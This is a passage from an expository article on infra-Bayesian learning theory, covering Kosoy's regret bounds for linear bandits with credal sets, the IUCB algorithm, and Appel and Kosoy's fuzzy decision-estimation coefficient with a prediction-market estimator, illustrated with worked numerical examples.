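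Kosoy replied in the comments under the post that an agent that touches the stove may be exploring, and that chemists may once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring and had learned that the stove burns. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching it. But she argued that a natural algorithm with such a bound would repeatedly pick a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follow the best policy under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. She also thinks it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains.

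She looked for a stronger requirement that would rule out the behaviour. She first considered requiring the agent to converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis, but she soon found a problem. Suppose a bad observation gives a loss of 1, a good one gives no loss, and pressing a button adds a loss of 0.1. If the hypothesis places no constraints on the environment, pressing the button after each good observation is still optimal, because good observations never occur in the worst case. With noise, they sometimes occur, and the only optimal policy is never to press the button. But under a narrower hypothesis, pressing the button might cause the next good observation. Both hypotheses can be true at once, and no policy meets the requirement for both.

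She tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, since a rich enough prior always includes some way in which doing so helps. This is a fair defence of exploration, but it doesn't remove the gap Matolcsi found, because the regret bound also permits the agent to touch the stove when no hypothesis gives it a reason to.

### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has also used learnability to ask whether some other rule could replace maximin. She considers rules that score a policy on short stretches of its history, taken from a random point in the agent's lifetime. A policy and a hypothesis produce a credal set of distributions over such stretches, and a decision rule assigns each credal set a number. For maximin, this number is the lowest expected reward in the set. We can define regret the same way for any other continuous rule, as the shortfall from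 the highest number any policy achieves, and ask whether natural classes remain learnable.

Some rules pass. One is a weighted average of the best and worst cases,

$$t\,\max_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[r]+(1-t)\,\min_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

for any $t$ between 0 and 1. On the interval [0.4, 0.95], this rule values acting at $0.4+0.55t$, so the agent acts rather than waits if $t$ is above about 0.18. Rules under which a larger set never has a lower value also seem to pass. They amount to assuming that nature cooperates with the agent, and Kosoy doesn't find them very interesting.

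If a decision rule other than maximin adds the worst case for one reward function to the worst case for another, nature can use a different distribution for each, and classes that are learnable under maximin are in general no longer learnable. The same is true in general if a worst case is added to a rule that rewards larger sets.

Kosoy left open whether any continuous rules pass other than the weighted averages and the cooperative ones. If none do, that would be a new kind of argument for maximin, because the axioms that decision theorists have used to derive such rules don't involve learning. The argument wouldn't single out maximin, which is only the weighted average with $t=0$. The reason to choose $t=0$ would still be the guarantee that comes with maximin.

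## Regret bounds for bandits with linear constraints

A *stochastic linear bandit* is a standard model for learning with infinitely many arms. Each arm is a vector $x$ with expected reward $\theta\cdot x$, where the unknown vector $\theta$ is the same for every arm. If the vectors have ten coordinates, the agent has only ten numbers to learn, however many arms there are.

Kosoy's 2024 thesis extends this idea to credal sets. Each hypothesis gives linear equations that the expected outcome of each arm must satisfy, and nature chooses freely among the distributions that satisfy them. The agent knows the form of the equations but not their coefficients. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy compares her regret bound with that of Tian and colleagues. Their hypotheses include states, which hers do not, but her bound depends on the number of unknown parameters rather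 than the number of arms.

### Traffic lights

Kosoy uses traffic lights to motivate the setting. Suppose a driver chooses a route to work each morning, and each route has one light. The driver can't predict the colours, because the lights may follow a timetable, respond to other cars, or break down for a week. But the effect of a red light is stable. On route $a$ it makes the driver late with a fixed, unknown probability $q_a$, and after a green light the driver is always on time. The outcome records both the colour and whether the driver was late, so the hypothesis consists of two equations:

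$$P(\text{red and late})=q_a\,P(\text{red}),\qquad P(\text{green and late})=0.$$

The equations don't restrict how often the light is red, so in the worst case it is always red. If being on time is worth 1, route $a$ therefore guarantees $1-q_a$. To connect the routes, we can let $q_a$ be a weighted sum of a few features of the route, such as queue length and the distance left to drive, with the same unknown weights for every route. A driver with a thousand routes and two features then has two weights to learn.

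Suppose the driver believes that $q$ is 0.3 on the main road when it is really 0.8, and that a back road guarantees 0.6. If the light on the main road is green for the first 1,000 days, the driver learns nothing about $q$ but is on time every day. Once the light starts turning red, 20 red lights should produce about 16 late arrivals instead of the six the driver expected, which is enough to send the driver to the back road. Nature can hide the true $q$ only by keeping the light green, and while it does, the driver is on time.

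### Lines through a triangle

Kosoy's geometric example has three outcomes, A, B and C. Let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for the others. Each distribution over the outcomes is a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, and the centre gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The expected reward equals the probability of A, which rises linearly from 0 on side BC to 1 at corner A.

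Each credal set is the part of a line through the centre that lies inside the triangle. No arm can guarantee more than 1/3, because nature can always choose the centre. The arm whose line is parallel to BC guarantees 1/3, since A has the same probability everywhere on that line. Tilting the line lowers the probability of A at one end, so a line 5 degrees off parallel guarantees 0.298, a line 10 degrees off guarantees 0.258, and a line 30 degrees off passes through corner B or C and guarantees 0.

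Now let the arms be angles. Each arm turns the line by its own angle, starting from an unknown direction shared by all arms. This direction determines the credal sets of all the arms, even though there are infinitely many. Every hypothesis has the same maximin value, 1/3, and the hypotheses differ only in which arm achieves it.

These credal sets are *affine*, meaning that a set containing two distributions also contains every other distribution on the straight line through them, including those beyond the two. The interval [0.6, 0.9] in the wait-or-act problem is convex but not affine, because the line through its endpoints continues down to 0 and up to 1. An affine set therefore has no width in some directions and extends as far as probabilities allow in the others. One of the surprises Kosoy lists in *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* is that affine sets are easier to learn than general convex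 sets.

### What the setting assumes

The general theory needs four assumptions:

- Outcomes lie in a bounded, convex region $D$ of a finite-dimensional space, and the reward depends linearly on the outcome. The expected reward then depends only on the mean outcome.
- A hypothesis restricts only the mean outcome of each arm. Any distribution with a permitted mean is possible.
- The permitted means are the points of $D$ that satisfy a set of linear equations, and the coefficients of those equations are themselves linear in the hypothesis's parameters.
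- Every hypothesis permits at least one mean for every arm, so it never declares an arm's outcome impossible.

With finitely many outcomes, as in both examples, we can represent each outcome as a corner of $D$. The mean outcome is then just the list of probabilities, and the first two assumptions don't exclude anything. In symbols, a hypothesis is a vector $z$ with $Z$ coordinates, and the permitted means for arm $a$ are

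$$K_z(a)=\{\,y\in D:\;F_a(z,y)=0\,\},$$

where $F_a$ is linear in $z$ and linear in $y$, and produces $W$ numbers, one for each equation. The traffic lights have $W=2$. The triangle has $W=1$ and $Z=2$, because a direction in the plane takes two coordinates.

The third assumption lets the agent generalise. If the coefficients could vary arbitrarily with the hypothesis, the results on one arm might give no information about the next.

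### Optimism until the outcomes contradict it

Kosoy's algorithm is IUCB, short for imprecise upper confidence bound. It maintains a *confidence set* of hypotheses that the outcomes have not contradicted, starting with the whole class. It picks the hypothesis in this set with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It keeps playing the arm as long as the average outcome stays close to the credal set that the hypothesis assigns to that arm. When the average strays too far, the algorithm removes the hypotheses that the average contradicts and picks again from those that remain.

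The algorithm tests averages because a single outcome gives very little information. Nature may use a different distribution in every round, but the true credal set is convex, so the average of the distributions nature has used on an arm also lies in that arm's set. After $n$ rounds on that arm, the average observed outcome differs from the mean of this average distribution only by sampling noise, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

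In the triangle, suppose the agent's first hypothesis is wrong by 10 degrees. The agent plays an arm expecting A to have probability 1/3, but nature holds the probability at 0.258. After 400 rounds, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.022, so the shortfall of 0.076 is about 3.5 standard errors. The agent then drops the hypothesis, having lost about 30 units of reward.

The agent has also learned a lot about the other arms. The true line passes through the centre and the point nature has been using, and the agent knows this point well enough to fix the line's direction to within about 5 degrees. If its next hypothesis is off by that much, it loses at most 0.035 a round.

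If nature chooses the centre every time, the agent never finds out which direction is right, but it has no regret because every arm earns 1/3 a round on average. Kosoy and Pathak make the same point about linear constraints in general, that an agent can't discover the directions nature never uses and doesn't need to discover them.

### From runs of play to total regret

The agent is optimistic, so as long as the true hypothesis is in the confidence set, the hypothesis it picks has a maximin value at least as high as the true one. If the agent then plays one arm for $n$ rounds, its average outcome stays within about $b/\sqrt n$ of what it expected, where $b$ grows very slowly with the horizon. It therefore loses at most about $b\sqrt n$ over those rounds.

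If there are $M$ such runs and their lengths add up to $T$, the total loss is at most about

$$b\sqrt{n_1}+\dots+b\sqrt{n_M}\;\le\;b\sqrt{M\,T},$$

with equality when the runs are equally long. The equations are linear in the hypothesis, so each contradiction removes a substantial part of the confidence set. As a result, $M$ grows only logarithmically with $T$. Total regret is therefore of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary linear bandit.

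Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only logarithmically in $T$, for problems with a positive *gap*. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference between the best arm's expected reward and the next best. That difference isn't enough here, because nature can hold a bad arm's reward just below the benchmark instead of at its worst, and the agent then takes a long time to notice the loss.

A gap between promises does help. Suppose that every hypothesis that could lead the agent to a wrong arm promises at least $g$ more than the true maximin value. If the agent plays that arm for $n$ rounds without a contradiction, its reward must be close to the higher promise. Its loss is then at most

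$$b\sqrt n-gn\;\le\;\frac{b^2}{4g},$$

however long the run lasts. With $b=2$ and $g=0.1$, this is 10 units. Without a gap, the limit for a run of a million rounds would be 2,000. The wait-or-act agent that gave up after 334 failures had a gap of this kind, because its narrow hypothesis promised 0.6 and waiting was worth 0.5. The triangle has no gap, since every hypothesis promises 1/3, so there only the $\sqrt T$ bound applies.

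### What the factors in the bound mean

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy give the thesis's general bound as

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;Z^2\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\,\sqrt{W\,T}.$$

The number of arms and the number of outcomes don't appear in the bound. The dimension $Z$ is the number of parameters of a hypothesis, and the dimension $W$ is the number of equations per arm. Similar quantities appear in classical theory, but $S$ and $R$ have no classical counterpart.

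$S$ is the "generalized sine". It measures how sharply the equations cut through the outcome space, as opposed to grazing its edge. Take a point $p$ that satisfies an arm's equations but lies outside $D$, so that it isn't a possible mean. If $K$ is the set of permitted means, $S$ must satisfy

$$\mathrm{dist}(p,D)\;\ge\;S\cdot\mathrm{dist}(p,K)$$

for every such point, every arm and every hypothesis. If a line crosses a straight wall at an angle $\alpha$, moving a distance $t$ along it past the wall takes us only $t\sin\alpha$ away from the wall, which explains the name. In the triangle, every line through the centre meets a side at an angle of at least 30 degrees, so $S=1/2$.

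The factor $1/S+1$ follows from this condition. Suppose the average outcome is within $e$ of a point $p$ that satisfies the equations exactly. The average lies in $D$, so $p$ is within $e$ of $D$, and therefore within $e/S$ of $K$. The average is then within $e+e/S$ of $K$. In the triangle, this bound is $3e$.

Suppose the outcome space is a disc of radius 1, the equation fixes the height of the mean, and the reward is the mean's horizontal position. At height 0 the permitted means form a diameter, and $S=1$. At height 0.995, where the line is nearly tangent to the disc, they form a short chord from about $-0.10$ to $0.10$, and $S$ is only 0.1. If the agent takes the height to be 0.995 but it is really 0.985, the chord runs from $-0.17$ to $0.17$, so an error of 0.01 in the equation lowers the guarantee by 0.07. The same error at height 0 would move the ends of the diameter by only 0.00005.

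The narrow credal set therefore has the worse bound here. Nature has much less freedom on the short chord than on the diameter, but the short chord's endpoints are harder for the agent to locate. How hard a credal set is to learn depends on both its width and how it meets the boundary.

The agent learns by checking how far the two sides of an equation differ, and the "generalized condition number" $R$ converts this difference into a distance between outcomes. $R$ is roughly the ratio of the strongest to the weakest response of a hypothesis's equations to a change in the outcome, across all the arms. If the response is 1 on one arm and 0.1 on another, $R$ is at least 10, and a discrepancy of 0.02 in the second arm's equation could correspond to an error of 0.2 in the mean outcome. Rescaling that arm's equation may fix the imbalance for one hypothesis, but not always for all hypotheses at once.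 In the triangle the response is the same in every direction, so $R=1$. With $Z=2$ and $W=1$, the bound for the triangle is $12\sqrt T$, or 0.012 per round over a million rounds.

*Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* singles out credal sets defined by conditional probabilities, such as the traffic lights, as well behaved in both respects. For example, a point can satisfy the traffic equations but not be a real distribution because it gives "red" a probability of $-0.1$. The equations split this between "red and late" and "red and on time" in the ratio $q_a$ to $1-q_a$, so neither part can be positive. If we measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability, the nearest distribution and the nearest permitted distribution are both 0.2 away from the point. $S$ is therefore 1, its best value, even if $q_a$ is so small that a red light almost never makes the driver late.

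Kosoy suspects that one of the two new parameters is an artefact of how the hypotheses are set up. Her alternative uses measures whose total mass can be less than 1. One can impose the equations, discard everything with negative probabilities, and then add all the smaller measures, or one can add the smaller measures before discarding the negative ones. The two orders give different sets, and she thinks the second might make the parameter unnecessary.

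### What no algorithm can avoid

The $\sqrt T$ in the bound can't be improved in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. In Kosoy and Pathak's translation, the outcome is the reward, a number between $-1$ and 1, and each hypothesis fixes its mean at $\theta\cdot x$. The one mean that satisfies this equation is already a possible outcome, so there is no near-tangency and $S=1$. Nature can still choose any distribution with that mean, including the one in the ordinary bandit. An algorithm that did better than $\sqrt T$ would therefore violate the known lower bound for ordinary linear bandits.

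When the arms fill a ball in $d$ dimensions, the classical lower bound on regret grows like $d\sqrt T$. The same translation shows that this bound also applies to a learner with credal sets.

Kosoy also proves lower bounds for particular families of problems in which every algorithm's regret must increase as $S$ falls or as $R$ rises. The dependence on these two parameters therefore doesn't come only from IUCB or its analysis. But these bounds don't show that regret must grow in proportion to $1/S$ and $R$ in every problem, and the factor $Z^2$ in the upper bound left a clear gap above the classical $d$.

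### Why "at least this much" is hard to learn

A more obvious way to state a partial hypothesis is as an inequality on the reward. An agent might suppose that arm $x$ has mean reward at least $\theta\cdot x$, and that nature can choose any mean reward above that. This restriction is convex but not affine. IUCB's guarantees don't cover it, and such hypotheses can be very hard to learn.

Let the arms be all the unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space, and let $\theta$ be one of them. The best arm is $\theta$ itself, which guarantees a reward of 1. Nature can then give an average reward of exactly 1/2 for every arm more than 60 degrees from $\theta$, and exactly $\theta\cdot x$ for every other arm $x$. This satisfies the inequality, because $\theta\cdot x$ is below 1/2 for the arms more than 60 degrees away, and the other arms get exactly the minimum the hypothesis guarantees.

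Every arm outside the cone looks the same, so an agent that pulls one learns only that $\theta$ is not within 60 degrees of it. In 100 dimensions, a cone of this size contains fewer than one direction in three million. The agent therefore needs at least 1.5 million pulls for an even chance of finding the cone, whatever order it tries the arms in, and it loses 1/2 on each pull until it does.

The problem is easy if each arm's mean reward is exactly $\theta\cdot x$, because the agent can estimate the coordinates of $\theta$ by repeatedly pulling 100 perpendicular arms. This method fails when $\theta\cdot x$ is only a lower bound on the mean reward, because the agent can't tell whether a reward of 1/2 is the guaranteed minimum or well above it.

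This is consistent with the results for finitely many arms. Exp3 learns any robust bandit with $k$ arms, including those defined by inequalities, but its regret grows like $\sqrt{k}$. Here it would need millions of arms to be sure of including one near $\theta$.

Richer feedback can turn the inequality back into an equation. Suppose the agent sees both its reward $r$ and nature's bonus $u$, which can't be negative. The hypothesis then becomes

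$$\mathbb E[r]-\mathbb E[u]=\theta\cdot x.$$

The guarantee is still $\theta\cdot x$, because the bonus may be zero. But every pull now gives information about $\theta$, whatever bonus nature adds, and 100 directions are enough again. $S$ is not a problem either, because the possible values of the reward and the bonus form a rectangle, and the line defined by the equation always crosses its sides at 45 degrees, which gives $S\approx0.71$.

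The colour of the traffic light serves the same purpose. A driver who records only whether she was late can say that she will be on time on the main road with probability at least 0.7. If she also records the colour, she can say that a red light makes her late with probability exactly 0.3, however the city runs the lights.

If the agent observes only the reward, linear equations can express very little. The mean reward is a single number, so an equation either fixes it, as in an ordinary bandit, or leaves it free. For an affine hypothesis to be useful, the agent must also observe some feature of the outcome that varies with the part nature controls. The theory therefore applies even when the agent knows very little about how often something happens, provided the agent can see when it happens and its consequences are stable.

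### From $Z^2$ to $Z$

Kosoy published an abridged version of the thesis in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. By then she and Appel had already improved the bound. Using a more general method based on the decision-estimation coefficient, Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor $Z^2$ to $Z$ and leave the others as they were:

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;Z\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\,\sqrt{W\,T}.$$

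The proof covers finite sets of arms and outcomes of any size, because the bound doesn't depend on their sizes. Regret now grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space at the same rate as in classical linear bandits.

For hypotheses with ten parameters, the factor falls from 100 to 10. Suppose the other quantities have the same values as for the triangle, $S=1/2$, $R=1$ and $W=1$, and ignore constants and logarithms as before.

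| Rounds | Earlier bound per round | 2025 bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret per round can't exceed 1 and a bound of 3 per round is uninformative. On these figures, the earlier bound becomes informative only after 90,000 rounds, and the new one after 900. The new bound guarantees any given average regret in a hundredth as many rounds.

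The comparison is between two guarantees, and IUCB may well do better in practice than the bound Kosoy proved for it. Neither algorithm came with a proof that it runs in reasonable time. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits*, Kosoy calls the 2025 gain a slight improvement and values the thesis mainly as a test on a toy model, which showed that learning with credal sets doesn't automatically require an impossible amount of data. She leaves open whether linear models will have any place in a final theory, and whether the bounds extend from credal sets to the more general infradistributions that an agent needs when it updates.

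## A general test of learnability and its use in reinforcement learning

The improvement from $Z^2$ to $Z$ came from a method that doesn't depend on linear equations. Appel and Kosoy define a number for any class of robust bandits, and how fast this number shrinks largely determines whether an agent can learn the class. They adapted the number from the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses with a single member.

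The coefficient is the regret that remains under the best compromise between taking the action that looks best and trying the others. Every learner faces this conflict. An agent that always takes the action that looks best under its forecast of what each action will produce learns nothing about the others, and one of them may be much better, but if it often tries the others, it loses reward whenever the forecast was right.

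### Distances between forecasts and sets

To calculate the coefficient, we need a measure of how quickly observations reveal that a forecast is wrong. The *Hellinger distance* $D$ between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ satisfies

$$D^2(P,Q)\;=\;1-\sum_o\sqrt{P(o)\,Q(o)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6, $D^2$ is about 0.005. For 0.5 and 0.9, it is about 0.106. Over $n$ independent flips, the squared distance grows to $1-(1-D^2)^n$, so an observer needs roughly $1/D^2$ flips to tell the coins apart, which is about 200 for the first pair and about ten for the second.

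For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use a one-way distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$:

$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)\;=\;\max_{P\in\Psi}\,\min_{Q\in\Phi}\,D(P,Q).$$

This distance is small when $\Psi$ lies almost entirely inside $\Phi$. For example, a forecast of exactly 0.5 is at distance 0 from the interval [0.4, 0.95], because the interval contains 0.5. If the forecast is right, no number of observations will contradict the interval. In the other direction the distance is about 0.39, because the interval also allows a probability of 0.95, and observations generated with that probability would soon contradict a forecast of 0.5.

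A hypothesis that allows anything is at distance 0 from every forecast, so no evidence counts against it. This does no harm as long as its maximin value is low.

### Regret against information

The wait-or-act agent has a narrow hypothesis, [0.6, 1], with maximin value 0.6, and a wide one, [0, 1], with maximin value 0.5. Suppose the agent currently forecasts that acting will succeed with probability 0.4.

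If the agent acts with probability $q$ and the forecast is right, its expected reward is $0.5-0.1q$. This is $0.1q$ below the maximin value of the wide hypothesis and $0.1+0.1q$ below that of the narrow one. The squared distance from 0.4 to [0.6, 1] is 0.0202, and both hypotheses agree with the forecast about waiting. Averaged over the agent's choice of action, the squared distance from the forecast is therefore $0.0202q$ for the narrow hypothesis and 0 for the wide one.

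One classical version of the coefficient counts only the hypotheses within a tolerance $\varepsilon^2$ of the forecast. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent can put the narrow hypothesis outside the tolerance by acting in slightly more than 0.5 per cent of rounds. The coefficient then counts only the loss from those few actions, about 0.0005 a round. But if the narrow hypothesis is true, the agent loses about 0.1 a round, and the calculation does not limit that loss. Appel and Kosoy could not prove a regret guarantee for hypotheses beyond such a sharp cutoff.

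Their *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* replaces the cutoff with weights. The agent first chooses a distribution $p$ over actions. An adversary that knows $p$ then gives each hypothesis $H$ a weight $w_H$, with a total of at most 1, so as to make the agent's weighted regret as large as possible. The weighted squared distance from the forecast must stay within $\varepsilon^2$. A hypothesis at twice the tolerance can therefore have a weight of 1/2, so half of its regret counts. In symbols,

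$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar e)=\min_p\max_w\Big\{\sum_H w_H\big(v_H-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\bar r(a)]\big):\ \sum_H w_H\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar e(a)\to K_H(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the class, $v_H$ is the maximin value of $H$, and $K_H(a)$ is the credal set that $H$ assigns to action $a$. The forecast for $a$ is $\bar e(a)$, and its expected reward is $\bar r(a)$.

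In the example, the narrow hypothesis can have a weight of at most $\varepsilon^2/(0.0202q)$, and the wide one takes the rest. The weighted regret is

$$0.1q+0.1\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{0.0202\,q},$$

where the first part is the cost of acting and the second is the risk of overlooking the narrow hypothesis. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best choice is $q\approx0.07$ and the coefficient is about 0.014. The agent should therefore act in 7 per cent of rounds, although its forecast implies that each attempt costs 0.1. In general, the coefficient for this forecast is about $1.4\,\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of 0.1, which is what the agent risks if it never acts.

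The trade-off can also be written with a weight $\gamma$ on information. The agent minimises the largest value of its regret minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance. Adding $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ to this minimum and minimising the sum over $\gamma$ gives the fuzzy coefficient again. In the example, the best $\gamma$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 70.

The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$, is the largest value over all forecasts. Appel and Kosoy show that forecasts with a single distribution for each action are enough to reach it. For the two hypotheses about acting, the forecast of 0.4 gives about the largest value, so the class coefficient also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

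Widening a set doesn't always make it harder to learn. If the narrow hypothesis allowed [0.55, 1] instead of [0.6, 1], the coefficient would still be about $1.4\,\varepsilon$ at the worst forecast, but its maximum would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The wider interval is harder to distinguish from a bad forecast, but it also guarantees less, and here the two effects cancel.

A large class can prevent the coefficient from shrinking at all. Suppose there are $k$ arms and $k$ hypotheses, and under each hypothesis a different arm always succeeds while the others can do anything. If the forecast gives every arm an even chance, any hypothesis agrees with it everywhere except on its own arm. The agent can do no better than spread its choices evenly, and the coefficient is

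$$0.5\cdot\min(1,\;3.4\,k\,\varepsilon^2).$$

With 1,000 arms, it stays at 0.5 until $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.017. With infinitely many arms, it stays at 0.5 however small $\varepsilon$ is, because some arms always have a negligible chance of being tried.

### From forecasts to decisions

The coefficient is defined for a given forecast. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, *Estimations to Decisions* (E2D), gets a forecast from a separate estimator in every round. It then solves the minimisation above, samples an action from the resulting distribution $p$, and passes the outcome back to the estimator. It also adds up each hypothesis's squared distance from the forecasts so far, and drops any hypothesis whose total exceeds a limit $\beta$.

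The estimator must satisfy two conditions. With high probability, the total squared distance from its forecasts to any true hypothesis must be at most $\beta$. The total amount by which it overestimates the reward of the agent's actions must also be at most some limit $\alpha$.

A limit on inaccuracy is enough in classical theory, where accurate forecasts can't overestimate rewards for long, but it isn't enough with credal sets. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 on some arm, and the arm yields 0.8 every time. An estimator that always forecasts 0.9 is perfectly accurate by the one-way distance, because 0.9 is also at least 0.7. If another arm reliably yields 0.85, the agent will keep choosing the arm that yields 0.8 and lose 0.05 a round, while the rewards it sees remain consistent with the hypothesis.

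Averaging past outcomes doesn't solve this, because nature can change its behaviour. If an arm succeeds in all of the first 500 rounds and fails in all of the next 500, the average falls only from 1 to 0.5. Using the average to predict each of the last 500 rounds gives a total of about 347 expected successes, but none occur. The overestimate grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The regret bound follows from splitting the agent's shortfall in each round into two parts:

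$$v_H-r_e(a)\;=\;\big(v_H-\bar r(a)\big)+\big(\bar r(a)-r_e(a)\big),$$

where $H$ is a true hypothesis and $r_e(a)$ is the expected reward in the actual environment. The total of the second part is at most $\alpha$. For the first part, let $x_t$ be the squared distance from the forecast to $H$ in round $t$, averaged over the agent's choice of action. If $x_t$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the adversary could have given $H$ full weight, so the expected shortfall is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$. If $x_t$ is larger, the adversary could still have given $H$ a weight of $\varepsilon^2/x_t$, so the expected shortfall is at most $x_t/\varepsilon^2$ times the coefficient.

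Since the values of $x_t$ add up to at most $\beta$, the first part comes to at most $(T+\beta/\varepsilon^2)$ times the coefficient over $T$ rounds. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$ makes this $2T$ times the coefficient. If each of the two limits fails with probability at most $\delta$, the full bound is

$$R_T\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

The argument shows why weights work better than a cutoff. The agent may lose a lot in a round where the forecast is far from the truth, but each such round uses up part of the limited total $\beta$. The algorithm needs to know $T$ in advance, but restarting it with double the horizon each time removes this requirement with only a small increase in regret.

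### A prediction market

Appel and Kosoy designed the *Robust Universal Estimator* to supply the forecasts by imitating a prediction market. The idea draws on several earlier forecasting methods, including Kosoy's own for incomplete models. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, and these bettors start with equal shares of half the total wealth. Nearly all the other half belongs to a pessimistic bettor, which profits when rewards are lower than the forecast. The last bettor has a tiny share and always backs the uniform distribution. It keeps the market from giving any outcome a probability of zero, since settling the bets involves dividing by these probabilities.

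For each action, the market chooses the forecast $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_B \zeta_B\cdot 2D^2(P\to K_B(a))\;+\;\zeta_{\text{pess}}\cdot\eta\,\mathbb E_P[r],$$

where $\zeta_B$ is the wealth of bettor $B$, $K_B(a)$ is the credal set it backs, and $\eta$ is a small stake of about $\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$. Wealthier bettors pull the forecast harder toward their sets, and the pessimist pulls it toward low rewards.

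After outcome $o$, the market multiplies each hypothesis bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_B(o)}{P(o)}}+D^2(P\to K_B(a)),$$

where $P_B$ is the distribution in the bettor's set that is closest to the forecast. It multiplies the pessimist's wealth by $1+\eta(\mathbb E_P[r]-r)$. Because $P$ minimises the first expression, total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome.

Suppose the market has only two bettors, with equal wealth, and one backs a chance of success in [0.6, 1] while the other backs a chance in [0, 0.4]. By symmetry, the forecast is 0.5. A success multiplies the first bettor's wealth by 1.1005 and the second's by 0.8995, and a failure does the reverse. If the first hypothesis is true, the first bettor gains at least 2 per cent a round on average, whichever chance in the interval applies. As its wealth grows, the forecast moves toward 0.6 and the disagreement shrinks.

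A bettor can never own more than the whole market, so a bettor for a true hypothesis can't keep profiting from bad forecasts. This yields the limit on inaccuracy. For a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\beta\;\le\;\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

The pessimist limits overestimation in the same way. It starts with about half the wealth, so it can at most double its money. In the example where the market forecasts 0.9 and the arm pays 0.8, its wealth would grow by a factor of $1+0.1\eta$ every round. With $T=10{,}000$, it would own the whole market after about 830 rounds, so the market can't keep making that forecast beyond then. In fact, the bettor for "at least 0.7" doesn't bet against any forecast above 0.7, so unless other bettors oppose the pessimist, it pulls the forecast down to about 0.7 at once.

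In general, the market limits total overestimation to

$$\alpha\;\le\;\sqrt T\,\Big(2\sqrt{\ln 2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big),$$

which doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses.

### How many hypotheses the agent can afford

$\beta$ depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. With $\delta=1/10{,}000$, a class of 1,000 hypotheses has $\beta\approx16.8$, and a class of a million has $\beta\approx23.7$. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the main term of the regret bound grows like $\sqrt\beta$, so the larger class raises it by about 19 per cent, assuming the extra hypotheses don't raise the coefficient. Adding hypotheses can never lower the coefficient, and the example with one hypothesis for each arm shows how much they can raise it.

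Even for a small class, the general bound may only become useful after many rounds. For the two hypotheses about acting, with $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=1/T$, the bound on regret is about 1,500. An agent that always waits has a regret of only 1,000, and the simple rule of giving up after too many failures has a regret far below both figures. The general bound falls below the regret of always waiting only after about 25,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it is about 0.018 per round.

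$\ln|\mathcal H|$ is infinite for an infinite class, so Appel and Kosoy instead use a *covering number* $\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\rho)$, the smallest number of hypotheses such that every member of the class is within distance $\rho$ of one of them for every action. Two hypotheses are within $\rho$ for an action if every distribution in either one's credal set is within $\rho$ of some distribution in the other's. They then fatten each chosen hypothesis by adding every distribution within $\rho$ of its credal sets, and run the market on the fattened hypotheses.

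If a hypothesis in the class is true, the fattened version of the nearest chosen one contains all its distributions, and is therefore true as well. In classical theory, this step isn't available, because a fattened distribution is no longer a single distribution. When there are finitely many outcomes, the market on fattened hypotheses has the limit

$$\beta\;\le\;\min_{\rho>0}\Big(2\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal N(\mathcal H,\rho)}{\delta}+8T\rho^2\Big).$$

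A smaller $\rho$ requires more hypotheses but introduces less error. Suppose the class contains, for every number $c$ between 0 and 1, the hypothesis that acting succeeds with probability at least $c$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=1/T$, the best $\rho$ is about 0.0035, which requires about 160 hypotheses and gives $\beta\approx31$. With two hypotheses, $\beta$ was about 10.6, so allowing every threshold only roughly triples the limit.

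More generally, if the covering number grows like $(1/\rho)^d$ as $\rho$ shrinks, $\beta$ grows like $d\log T$. In the linear bandits of the last section, $d$ is at most $2Z$, so estimation contributes a factor of about $\sqrt Z$ to the regret. The coefficient contributes another $\sqrt Z$, giving the factor $Z$ in the improved bound.

### When a class is learnable

E2D learns the class at a power-law rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the agent has an estimator for which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. The bounds on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must hold with a failure probability $\delta$ that also shrinks like a power of $T$. With the market estimator, $\alpha$ is always small enough, and so is $\beta$ unless the covering number grows too fast.

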